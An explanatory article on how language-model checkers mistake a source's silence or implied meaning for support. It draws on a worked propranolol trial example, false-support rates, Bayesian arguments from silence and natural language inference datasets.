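# How language models mistake a source's silence for support

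## What it means for a source to support a claim

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write answers with citations, and people also use them to check whether a cited text backs up what someone has written. A *checker* is a language model, or a smaller trained classifier, that receives a passage and a claim and judges whether the passage supports the claim. Checkers sometimes answer "supported" when the passage never deals with the claim at all. Whether that answer is a mistake, and what kind of mistake, is easiest to see on a short text. Here is an invented report of a trial of propranolol, a real drug that doctors prescribe to prevent migraine:

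> Doctors at two hospitals gave propranolol to 100 adults with frequent migraine and a placebo to another 100 for twelve weeks. In the propranolol group, 60 patients reported that their attacks had halved, compared with 30 in the placebo group. Some patients in the propranolol group reported tiredness.

And here are five claims about the trial:

| Claim | How it relates to the passage | Verdict |
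|---|---|---|
| Sixty patients on propranolol reported that their attacks had halved. | Appears in the passage | Supported |
| Twice as many patients reported halved attacks on propranolol as on the placebo. | Follows by arithmetic | Supported |
| Some patients on propranolol did not report tiredness. | The word "some" hints at it | Not addressed, on a strict reading |
| No patient died during the trial. | Nothing in the passage bears on it | Not addressed |
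| The treatment lasted six months. | Conflicts with "twelve weeks" | Contradicted |

A passage *supports* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. It *contradicts* a claim if the two cannot both be true. If neither holds, the passage does *not address* the claim. The passage above does not address the claim about deaths, because every sentence in it could be true both of a trial in which a patient died and of one in which nobody did. Studies also use names such as "neutral", "not found", "insufficient" and "not enough information" for this third verdict.

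Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write these relations in logical notation. A document D supports a sentence s if D ⊨ s, meaning that D logically implies s, and contradicts it if D ⊨ ¬s, where ¬s is the denial of s. They call support explicit if every event, relation or state in the sentence has an equivalent in the document, as with the sixty patients, and implicit if the sentence follows without such a match, as with "twice as many". Implicit support in this sense is still full support, although in ordinary speech "implicit" also covers hints.

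The source only implies the tiredness claim. A reader who sees "some patients" will usually assume that others were not tired, since a writer who knew that all 100 were tired would probably have written "all". But the sentence would still be true if all 100 were tired. The strict definition of support excludes implied meaning of this kind, though researchers disagree about whether a checker should accept it.

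### Truth and support are different questions

The claim that propranolol lowers blood pressure is true, and doctors prescribe the drug for that purpose, but the passage doesn't mention blood pressure. A checker judging whether the passage supports the claim should therefore answer "not addressed", however well established the claim is elsewhere. A passage can also support a false claim. If the hospitals miscounted and only 40 patients on propranolol had improved, the claim that 60 reported halved attacks could be false, but the passage would still support it.

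A claim labeled "not addressed" may still be true. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that reason over databases of linked facts, defines "unsupported" to include both true facts missing from the database and false claims that read fluently. If a cited text does not contain the evidence for a claim, readers who follow the citation cannot check the claim there, even if it is true.

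Ding and colleagues call a sentence "out-dependent" if the document does not imply it alone but does imply it when combined with outside knowledge. Their example is a news story that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary of the story credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times, which a reader can infer only by knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. The blood-pressure claim is also out-dependent by this definition, although it follows from outside knowledge alone and the passage contributes nothing. Ding and colleagues do not count knowledge of the language as outside knowledge. Some such exception is unavoidable, because nobody can read a passage without knowing its language.

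### Three routes to false support

*False support* is a verdict of "supported" on a claim that the passage does not support. A checker can make this error on the trial report in at least three ways.

One is omission. The report mentions no deaths, and a death would have been important enough to mention, so a reader might conclude that nobody died. This is an *inference from silence*, a conclusion drawn from the fact that a source does not mention something. Such an inference is sometimes sound. If the report had included a list of every death and serious side effect, the absence of deaths from that list would have been good evidence that nobody died. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) accordingly instructs its models to accept a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. But nothing in the report's three sentences about headaches and tiredness suggests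 that the writer set out to record deaths.

A checker can also mistake implied meaning for support, as with the tiredness claim. If it answers "supported" there, it has treated what "some" conveys to most readers as though the passage contained it. Unlike in the omission case, the passage does mention the subject, and the dispute is over how much its words mean.

The checker can also rely on what the model learned in training. It may mark "Propranolol lowers blood pressure" as supported because the claim matches that knowledge and the passage is about propranolol, even if the passage doesn't state the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gives a legal example that is harder to spot. A claim says an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the court's opinion mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a). That section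 does cover leaving the scene, so a checker that accepts the claim has supplied the content of the statute from memory. A lawyer might reply that the section number simply means that offence. Demir and Canbaz label the claim "not found" because their task allows no knowledge from outside the opinion, and the answer could change under a looser rule.

The verdict alone does not show how a checker reached it. A model could mark the claim about deaths "supported" because the report doesn't mention deaths, or because of its background knowledge that propranolol rarely kills.

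Some unsupported claims overstate what the source says rather than add something it doesn't mention. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, and has a checker classify each faulty claim as either overstating a point in the quotation or adding one that the quotation doesn't mention. Extending the trial's result from adults with frequent migraine to everyone with migraine would overstate it, while writing that nobody died would add a new point.

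### The mirror error

If we change the claim about deaths to its opposite, "A patient died during the trial", a checker that reasons from omission will answer "contradicted" because the report mentions no death. It is still inferring that what the report doesn't mention didn't happen. This inference wrongly treats silence as support for negative claims and as refutation of affirmative ones. The correct verdict on both claims is "not addressed".

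Saeed and Razniewski (2026) wrote a rule against this second error in *LLMpedia*. They had language models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another model to check claims from the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. The checker's written instructions (its prompt) include the sentence "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." If the evidence does not mention something, the checker must label any claim about it "insufficient", not "refuted". A "refuted" verdict requires a positive statement in the evidence that is incompatible with the claim.

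The prompt adds worked examples. For the claim that a school opened in 1920, the verdict is "refuted" if the evidence gives 1850 as the founding year, and "insufficient" if the evidence covers only the school's location in Paris and its art programmes. Saeed and Razniewski say that without this rule, a checker confuses "does not mention" with "refutes" and counts too many claims as false. Afterwards, a program searches the explanation attached to each "refuted" verdict and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds a phrase such as "does not mention".

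The slogan is too strong as a general principle, since silence can be evidence when a list is complete. But it is a sensible instruction for a checker with no sign that its source is complete. However, the filter acts only on "refuted" verdicts, so it would not catch a checker that wrote "the report does not mention any deaths, so the claim is supported."

### Where checkers make these judgements

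The simplest setting is citation checking, where a checker judges whether a cited paper, guideline or court case supports the sentence that cites it. In another setting, a system fetches documents related to a user's question, a model writes an answer from them, and a checker compares the answer with the documents. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that makes this comparison fast enough to run while a chatbot is replying.

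According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026), fact-checking usually consists of detecting a claim, retrieving evidence and verifying the claim against it, in that order. Only the last step involves judging support. Developers also use checkers to grade other models. In one part of the benchmark suite in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025), models answer from a supplied document and automated judges score whether each answer stays within it. A separate part tests what models know about the world, so the suite measures support and truth separately. If a judge wrongly finds an answer supported, the error affects the graded model's score.

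Checkers in these settings receive inconsistent instructions. *InsightRAG* (2026), which concerns the automatic writing of scientific surveys, tells its checker not to infer support from a paper's title or from outside knowledge. *WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing question-answering systems in companies, defines its score as grounding in the retrieved evidence but also tells the checker to mark common knowledge as supported. A claim can therefore pass on background knowledge even when the evidence doesn't mention it. The legal prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) has the checker consider whether a case supports a claim "explicitly or implicitly", but doesn't specify whether a hint is enough. *RankJudge* (2026), which builds tests for models that act as judges, has its checker skip negative claims unless the text contradicts them, because "absence is not verifiable at claim granularity".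 The checker would therefore skip the claim "No patient died" unless the text reported a death.

Mixed claims cause a similar difficulty. A passage might support the first half of "Some patients on propranolol reported tiredness, and no patient died" but not address the second. Google Cloud requires the facts to entail the whole claim, so it would count this one as ungrounded. *InsightRAG* has a label for partial support but adds those claims to the fully supported ones when it computes its "supported" rate, so the whole claim would count as supported there. Readers therefore need to know which rule a checker used before they call its verdict an error.

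### Counting the errors

Suppose a checker judges 100 claims, and careful readers have already settled the correct verdict on each. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Correct verdict | Checker: supported | Checker: not addressed | Checker: contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 78 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Not addressed | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The *false support rate* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker marks as supported. Twenty claims lack support and the checker passes nine of them, which makes 45%. Demir and Canbaz call this quantity the false entailment rate and define it as

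FER = P(ŷ = 1 | y ∈ {−1, 0}),

where y is the correct verdict, ŷ is the checker's verdict, and the values 1, 0 and −1 stand for supported, not found and refuted. They also compute it separately for the two kinds of unsupported claim. In the table the rate is 9 out of 15, or 60%, for claims that the passage does not address, and zero for contradicted claims. The combined 45% hides that difference, so a false support rate means little unless it comes with the kind of claim it covers.

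The checker makes the opposite mistake, a *false alarm*, when it flags a claim that the passage supports. It flags two of the 80 supported claims, a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

Overall accuracy in the table is 88%, because 78, 5 and 5 claims received the correct verdict. That looks respectable, even though the checker passes most of the claims the passage doesn't address, because supported claims make up four fifths of the set. A program that always answered "supported" would score 80%. If the checker had the same error rates on a set of 20 supported, 75 unaddressed and 5 contradicted claims, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, and it would pass 45 unaddressed claims.

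Merging two verdicts into one hides more of a checker's mistakes. *SemanticCite* (2025), a system for verifying academic citations, labels a claim "unsupported" whether the source contradicts it or doesn't address it. If the checker in the table were scored this way, its accuracy would rise to 89%, because the unaddressed claim it wrongly called contradicted would count as correct. The 60% figure could no longer be calculated, because the 15 unaddressed claims and the five contradicted ones would share a label.

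Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other, depending on the *acceptance threshold*, which is how strong the apparent support must be before a checker labels a claim "supported". Google Cloud lets customers set a citation threshold between 0 and 1, with 0.6 as the default, and a higher setting yields fewer but stronger citations. For the checker in the table, a stricter threshold would catch some of the nine false supports but would probably also flag some of the 78 claims it now passes correctly. Zhang and colleagues put their threshold in words, instructing their checker to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit, but only when two verdicts seem equally justified.

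## When silence is evidence: the theory

Historians make an *argument from silence* when they conclude that an event did not happen because a source that could have mentioned it does not. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) reports three conditions for such arguments, which John Lange drew from handbooks of historical method in 1966. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author must not have been able to overlook this one.

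Pliny the Younger's letters describe the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in detail but do not mention the destruction of Pompeii. He could hardly have been unaware of it, but he was writing about his uncle's death and his own escape, so his silence is weak evidence that the town survived. Likewise, the propranolol report does not set out to list deaths, so its silence about them is weak evidence that none occurred.

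The broader *argument from ignorance* treats a claim as true because nobody has disproved it, or as false because nobody has proved it. Philosophers since John Locke have called it a fallacy, but Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, disagree that it always is. It is silly to believe in ghosts because nobody has proved that they don't exist, but scientists routinely judge a drug safe because nobody has found side effects. On their account, the ghost argument is weak because our tests would probably miss ghosts even if there were any, and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

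An argument from silence can be sound even though a bare appeal to ignorance is not. The philosopher Douglas Walton attributed the difference to an unstated premise, which Stephens (2011) spells out in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it. Someone who finds no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin can conclude that no bear has visited, because a bear would have left tracks. A historian who knows what an author set out to record and was in a position to know has grounds for a premise of this kind.

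An argument from silence still yields only a probability. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes concludes from a stable dog's failure to bark that the dog knew the horse thief. Duncan points out that nobody tells Holmes the dog was quiet. He infers it because no witness mentions a bark. His conclusion therefore rests on two silences, and either could mislead him. The thief might have drugged the dog, or the witnesses might not have been paying attention.

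### Putting numbers on a silence

Bayes' theorem shows how far a silence should move a belief. Let H be a claim and s the observation that a source does not mention it. By the theorem, P(H | s) = P(s | H) × P(H) / P(s), and the same formula holds for the claim's denial, ¬H. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(s) and leaves

P(H | s) / P(¬H | s) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(s | H) / P(s | ¬H)].

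The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the claim once we have noticed the silence. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the silence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, illustrate a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's mind.

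The next table shows three invented cases. Each starts from even odds, or a probability of 50%. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Source and unmentioned claim | Silence if true | Silence if false | Odds after silence | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety report: a patient died | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | about 5% |
| Short news item: a patient died | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | about 47% |
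| Trial report: patients took the drug by mouth | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

The safety report would mention a death 95% of the time and the news item only 10% of the time. Neither would mention a death that had not happened. Leaving out any mention of a death nearly rules one out if the source is the safety report, but tells us almost nothing if it is the news item. The claim that the drug is taken by mouth is different. Authors usually leave it out when it is true because readers assume it, but they would probably mention an injection. This is the only one of the three cases in which silence favours a positive claim.

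Even odds are convenient to assume, but they are wrong for most claims. Suppose that before reading the news item, we put the chance that a patient died at 1%. The item's silence lowers that to about 0.9%, so our confidence that nobody died rises from 99% to about 99.1%. That confidence is justified, but we had nearly all of it before reading the item. If a checker marks "No patient died" as supported because the claim is this likely, it attributes to the article a probability that came almost entirely from the model's prior.

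Stephens uses the same theorem against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If evidence is more likely to turn up when a claim is true, then failing to find it is more likely when the claim is false, so the failure lowers the claim's probability at least a little. This holds only if someone has looked. A person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, and if nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that it is safe. Other knowledge can also cancel the inference. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks, which makes clean snow equally likely with or without a bear.

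Duncan objects that the theorem needs numbers historians cannot supply, because they have no way to measure how likely an author was to mention something. His example is Paul of Tarsus, whose letters contain few details of the life of Jesus. Whether that suggests Paul did not know them depends on whether he would have written them down, and Duncan thinks only an expert's judgement can settle that. The objection is fair, and it applies to the percentages in the table above. But the theorem still helps experts see what they have to judge, and often a rough comparison is enough, such as that a safety report is more likely than a news item to mention a death.

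An explicit statement is usually stronger evidence than an omission. Hahn and colleagues explain why with the example of a drug toxicity test. Suppose half of all drugs are toxic, and the test detects 70% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones. A positive result then makes toxicity 87.5% likely (0.7 / 0.8), while a negative result makes harmlessness 75% likely (0.9 / 1.2). When a drug is equally likely to be toxic or harmless before testing, a positive result is stronger evidence whenever the test is better at clearing harmless drugs than at catching toxic ones, provided the two rates add up to more than 100%. Documents are often like this test, because a careful author may well leave out a death that happened but seldom reports one that did not.

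### When silence favours a claim

Silence raises belief in a claim whenever the source would have been more likely to speak up if the claim were false. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This is no evidence either way if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith must be coming. The inference gets stronger as more people reply. If you start out 50% sure that Smith is coming, and there is an 80% chance that he has replied, the missing refusal is five times as likely if he is coming as if he isn't. Your belief that he is coming then rises to 83%.

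Young and colleagues consider a source that would like to deny something and doesn't. For example, a member of parliament might ask a finance minister whether a new tax policy has increased the national debt, in a country where lying to parliament is a crime. The minister wants people to think it hasn't. If she knows it hasn't, she will say so. If she knows it has, or doesn't know either way, she will ignore the question. Suppose we start at even odds that the policy has increased the debt. If there is an 80% chance that she knows the answer, her silence raises our belief that it has to 83%. If there is only a 20% chance that she knows, her silence raises it to just 56%, because ignorance is then a good explanation for her silence.

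Young and colleagues build this reasoning into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The truth of the claim and the source's expertise determine what the source believes. What the source says depends on that belief, on which answer it wants people to accept and how strongly, and on how much accuracy matters in the setting. A strongly biased source whose belief conflicts with its preferred answer lies if accuracy matters little and stays silent if accuracy matters a lot. An unbiased source reports any belief it has.

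Young and colleagues tested the network against people's judgments in two studies. In the first, 325 British participants each read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about a tax reform. The dialogues differed in whether the politician was the finance minister or a junior member of parliament, whether the question came in parliament or from a journalist in the street, and whether "yes" would have pleased or embarrassed the government. Participants then rated how confident a listener should be that the reform had succeeded or failed. A separate group of 49 people estimated the politicians' bias, expertise and pressure to be accurate, and the researchers fed those estimates into the network to predict the ratings.

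After a silence, participants thought the embarrassing answer more likely and the flattering answer less likely, and their beliefs shifted more when the politician was an expert or was speaking in parliament. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average ratings across the eight dialogues. That is a close fit, but it is to only eight averages, so it shows that the group's judgements followed the model, not that each person reasoned this way.

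The second study fitted the model less well. Its 185 participants, some of whom had incomplete data because of a programming error, considered a case in which Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed some misconduct at work. As the model predicts, Keith's silence made participants suspect Carl when the two were friends, and they were less suspicious when the two were enemies. But when the two were enemies, participants gave the silence more weight if Keith rarely saw Carl at work and if the question came up at a party instead of an official enquiry. The model predicts the opposite. Young and colleagues suspect that participants expected Keith to be loyal to a colleague, but they have not found a version of the network that includes loyalty and reproduces the results.

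Hahn and colleagues had earlier asked 72 students to rate arguments from four kinds of record: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Some arguments moved from the lack of a denial to a positive conclusion, such as that a book must be on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing. These averaged 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 10. Almost any set of answers on that scale would average significantly above zero, which is the result Hahn and colleagues stress. The differences between records are more informative. For the library catalogue, students rated the argument that a book is present because it isn't listed as missing at 6.16, and the argument that a book is absent because it isn't listed as present at only 4.0. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two further experiments in which people's judgements about missing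 data were consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

People can evidently draw sensible conclusions from silence when they know something about the source. But the politician and Keith both refused to answer a direct question. Researchers usually haven't faced the question raised by a later claim that cites their paper, so their silence on it is much less informative.

### Complete lists and their coverage

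The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls what makes these inferences reliable "epistemic coverage". *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* explains that a person who relies on a source has coverage when, for a high proportion of claims, they have evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. Someone with a source that good can treat a missing report as a sign that there was nothing to report. Coverage comes in degrees, and it may be good enough to support a guess but not a flat "no".

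*When Absence Is Evidence*, whose benchmark CROWN-QA tests whether models can tell the two situations apart, states a stricter condition for the flat "no". Write S(q) for the scope of a question and S(E) for the *coverage* of the evidence, here the range of cases about which it claims to be complete. An unlisted item may be denied only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E),

meaning that everything the question asks about falls within that coverage. Take the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any of its tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The top 20 results of a keyword search don't justify a "no", because they are not a complete list. The official index of the main track is complete, but the question also covers the other tracks. Only the official index of the whole conference is enough. The titles on display can be identical in all three cases,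 with none containing the phrase, so a reader who looks only at the titles cannot tell which answer is right. A complete list for the wrong year or the wrong group of patients fails in the same way as the main-track index.

Answering "no" when the condition fails is *over-closure*. The opposite mistake, under-closure, is to answer "unknown" when a complete list does cover the question.

The condition is the extreme case of the Bayesian calculation. If the list is complete for the question, a matching paper could not be missing from it, so P(s | H) is zero and so is the posterior probability, however likely a match seemed beforehand. Suppose instead that the main track contains 60% of the conference's papers, and that a matching paper is equally likely to be any paper at the conference. If the main-track index lists no match, the probability that one exists falls from, say, 50% to 29%. That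 is evidence against a match, but answering "no" would be over-closure.

### Two meanings of "closed-world"

In database research, the *closed-world assumption* is the rule that unlisted facts are false. Train timetables work this way. In an example that Hahn and colleagues borrow from Walton, a passenger wants to know whether the 13:00 from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable doesn't list Hatfield, so the passenger concludes that the train doesn't stop there. Under the *open-world assumption*, an unlisted fact is unknown.

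Some research on claim checking uses the same two names for different rules. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, which tests whether models check every part of a claim, call a checker closed-world if it accepts a claim only when the evidence supports every part of it and rejects everything else. Their open-world checker rejects a claim only when the evidence contradicts it and accepts everything else. Applied to a passage that does not mention deaths, the four rules give these answers:

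| Rule | "A patient died" | "No patient died" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world in databases: what is unlisted is false | False | True |
| Open-world in databases: what is unlisted is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Closed-world in Liu and colleagues: reject what is not supported | Reject | Reject |
| Open-world in Liu and colleagues: accept what is not contradicted | Accept | Accept |

For "A patient died", the two closed-world rules give similar results, since the database rule calls the claim false and the rule in Liu and colleagues rejects it. They differ on "No patient died". The database rule makes that claim true, which is false support if the passage is not a complete record of deaths, while the rule in Liu and colleagues rejects it. An instruction to "use the closed-world assumption" could therefore cause the mistake or prevent it, depending on which meaning the checker adopts. "Reject"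 cannot mean "call false" here, because the two claims cannot both be false. The open-world rule in Liu and colleagues accepts both claims, although they cannot both be true. Plain descriptions such as "treat unlisted items as false" and "reject what is not supported" avoid the confusion.

### Likely is not the same as supported

Suppose the detailed safety report leaves us 95% sure that nobody died. It still does not support that claim in the strict sense, because it does not rule out a death. Stephens grants defenders of the old motto that absence of evidence does not logically entail absence, even where it makes absence more probable.

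The 95% also depends on how often such reports mention deaths and how common deaths were to begin with, and neither fact is in the report. Two readers who disagree about these facts will reach different probabilities from the same text.

An omission can count as evidence if the source includes a statement that it is complete. If the report declared its list of deaths complete and the list was empty, the correct verdict on "No patient died" would be "supported". The timetable is a harder case because passengers usually know that it lists every stop, even though this isn't written on the page. On a strict reading, that knowledge comes from outside the passage, so a checker's instructions have to specify whether the checker may use it. For the safety report as it stands, the accurate answer is that the claim is probably true but the passage does not address it.

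## Does implied meaning count as support? Human judgements and labelling rules

The propranolol report mentions tiredness in "some patients", and most readers will infer that other patients were not tired. Linguists call a conclusion that the words suggest but don't literally express an *implicature*. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Jo ate some of the cake". This suggests that Jo left some, but the speaker can cancel the implicature without contradiction by adding, "In fact, Jo ate all of it."

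A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?", although neither implies that the cat yawned. A speaker who says "Jo's cat yawned" and then adds that Jo has no cat contradicts themselves. But a speaker can cancel the presupposition of the negative sentence, as in "Jo's cat didn't yawn, because Jo doesn't have a cat."

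The strict definition of support excludes implicatures, but it is less clear whether it excludes presuppositions. "Jo's cat yawned" can't be true unless Jo has a cat, so it supports the claim that Jo has one. "Jo's cat didn't yawn" supports that claim only if presuppositions are part of a sentence's literal meaning, and linguists disagree about whether they are.

### The case for counting what readers infer

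Early research on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, used the typical reader's judgement as its standard. Under the 2006 definition by Ido Dagan and colleagues, which Jeretič and colleagues quote, one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. By this standard, the trial report supports the claim that some patients were not tired.

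The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the test material for this task mixed different kinds of inference, and they wanted more examples of kinds that linguists could define. Christopher Manning replied that such inference is hard to circumscribe, "but you know it when you see it", and that language technology needs it. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered in "Circumscribing is not excluding" that sorting inferences into kinds does not mean throwing any of them out. According to Jeretič and colleagues, later datasets mostly adopted the commonsense standard, largely because untrained people can apply it.

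Ordinary conversation gives Manning's side a good argument. If Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie answers that she is too tired, a listener who doesn't realise that Sophie is declining has misunderstood her. Writers also rely on readers to draw such conclusions, so a checker that ignores implied meaning will wrongly flag faithful summaries.

But a "most likely true" standard would count the claim that nobody died in the propranolol trial as supported, even though that claim is likely with or without the report. A workable liberal standard has to require that the passage itself conveys the claim.

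As a compromise, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, propose that models accept implied claims but mark them as implied. They expect the distinction to be useful for generating citations and evaluating summaries, where a user may want to know which claims the text states and which a reader has to infer.

### The case for counting only what the source establishes

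*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for support. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm "According to P, s". The hearer first works out what the sentence means in context. For example, in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

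This definition is not very strict by itself. A generic hearer might well affirm that, according to the trial report, some patients were not tired. The strictness comes from the instructions to annotators, who label the examples. They must assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and they may accept a sentence only if all of it clearly follows from the source. A sentence fails if it has misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail. The guidelines also include a question from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR: would the source agree with this interpretation?

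The best argument for the strict rule is that implicatures depend on assumptions about the author. The writer of the trial report may have chosen "some patients" because the doctors asked only some of them about tiredness. If a summary states that other patients were not tired, its readers can't tell that the report only implied this, and the author is not there to correct it. Readers also expect to be able to check a cited claim in the source. Some citation checkers have strict instructions too, such as the ban on outside knowledge in *InsightRAG*.

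Even a strict rule has to allow some inference. Rashkin and colleagues consider a source that gives the running times of the three "Lord of the Rings" films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept the claim, a reader must add the figures, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. They class this as a difficult case because the background knowledge may vary between people.

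A lot of human writing also fails this rule. When annotators applied it to summaries that journalists had written for their own news articles, they judged only 54% of the understandable ones fully attributable. Three automatic summarisers scored between 87% and 99%, and those that copied most scored highest. Some of the journalists' failures may not involve implied meaning, but people who know a story evidently include things the article doesn't establish.

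### Labelling implications separately

Jeretič and colleagues used both standards, so the same pair of sentences can have two correct answers. Their dataset, IMPPRES, contains more than 25,000 pairs that a program generated from templates. For a passage with "some" and a claim with "not all", the "logical" label is neutral and the "pragmatic" label is entailment. They tested BERT, an early language model, after training it on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. On pairs involving "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic labels and 36% the logical ones. It also accepted many presuppositions, even under negation. But it treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, so it understood those words too poorly for its answers on that scale to show a preference for either standard. *Let's CONFER* (2025) extends this work to presuppositions in conditional sentences, where it finds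 that two of BERT's successors mistake neutral claims for entailments.

The dataset that Havaldar and colleagues built, Implied NLI, uses four labels. Sophie's reply to the party invitation yields one claim for each:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Sophie claims to be too tired. | Explicit entailment |
| Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening. | Implied entailment |
| The party will take place outside. | Neutral |
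| Sophie is excited to attend the party this evening. | Contradiction |

An explicit entailment follows from the wording and grammar of the passage, including paraphrase and what its pronouns refer to. An implied entailment takes a further mental step, which may involve logic, world knowledge, conversational conventions or figurative language. This broad category would include both "Twice as many patients reported halved attacks", which the trial report strictly supports, and the hint about tiredness, which it doesn't. A checker that accepts every implied entailment will therefore accept some claims that fail the strict test.

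To build the dataset, Havaldar and colleagues took 10,000 examples from four existing collections, two of indirect answers to questions and two of social norms. They had Google's Gemini-Pro model turn each example into a passage and an implied claim, then alter that claim to produce an explicit, a neutral and a contradictory one. This gave 40,000 pairs of passages and claims. Earlier attempts had left clues in the wording, such as shorter neutral claims and negations in nearly all the contradictions. Deriving the other claims from the implied one reduced these differences but did not remove them. A model that saw only the claims still chose the right label 59.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

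Some of the labels are debatable. In one passage, Teresa asks her colleague Alicia whether she wants to hang out after work, and Alicia says she could do with a stiff drink. The dataset labels "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" as implied but "Alicia would benefit from a night out" as neutral. A reader could reasonably think that both statements follow from the passage, or that neither does.

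Havaldar and colleagues first tested models they had trained on four older datasets, which contain few implied entailments. These models recognised 90% to 98% of the explicit claims as entailed. Three of them recognised only 50% to 53% of the implied claims, and the fourth recognised 71%. Havaldar and colleagues regard the low scores on implied claims as a failure to understand implication, but many of the models' rejections would be correct under Rashkin and colleagues' rule.

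Training on Implied NLI made a large difference. After this training, T5-XXL, an older Google model, reached 92.4% accuracy on the four labels and 88.5% on implied claims. Six larger models, tested in August 2024 with eight examples in their prompts, scored between 69% and 77% overall and between 61% and 74% on implied claims. These scores understate how often the larger models accepted an implication, because labelling an implied claim "explicit" also counted as an error.

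Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, repeated the test with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. Given the label definitions but no examples, Jev scored 76.8%, almost the same as the best prompted model in 2024. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, reached 85.9% after training on 500 labelled examples. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute Jev's shortfall, with medium confidence, to labelling conventions that can't be inferred from the label names. That is plausible for a boundary as debatable as the one in Alicia's case, but there is little evidence for it on this dataset. Adding written conventions to Jev's instructions raised its scores by an average of 2.5 points, but none of those instructions were for Implied NLI. The trained models may also have learned to use clues in the claims' wording.

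### Does training on implications lead to false support?

A model that learns to accept implied claims might also start to accept claims that the passage doesn't address. Havaldar and colleagues do not report an error rate for neutral claims, but their other figures set an upper limit. The test set has 4,000 claims, 1,000 for each label. T5-XXL was 92.4% accurate overall, which means about 304 errors. It was 88.5% accurate on implied claims, which accounts for about 115 of them. Even if the other 189 errors all came from accepting neutral claims, its false support rate on neutral claims would be about 19%. So it had not learned to accept every plausible claim, at least among claims that resembled its training data.

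In a second experiment, Havaldar and colleagues trained T5-XXL on the four older datasets, measured its accuracy, and then trained it further on Implied NLI, with explicit and implied claims merged into one "entailed" label. Its accuracy on Implied NLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%. On one of the older datasets it fell from 93.4% to 92.1%, and on the other three it changed by less than a percentage point.

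These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because overall accuracy can stay the same while one kind of error replaces another. If the model became more likely to label claims "entailed", it would wrongly accept more neutral claims but wrongly reject fewer entailed ones, and the two changes could cancel out.

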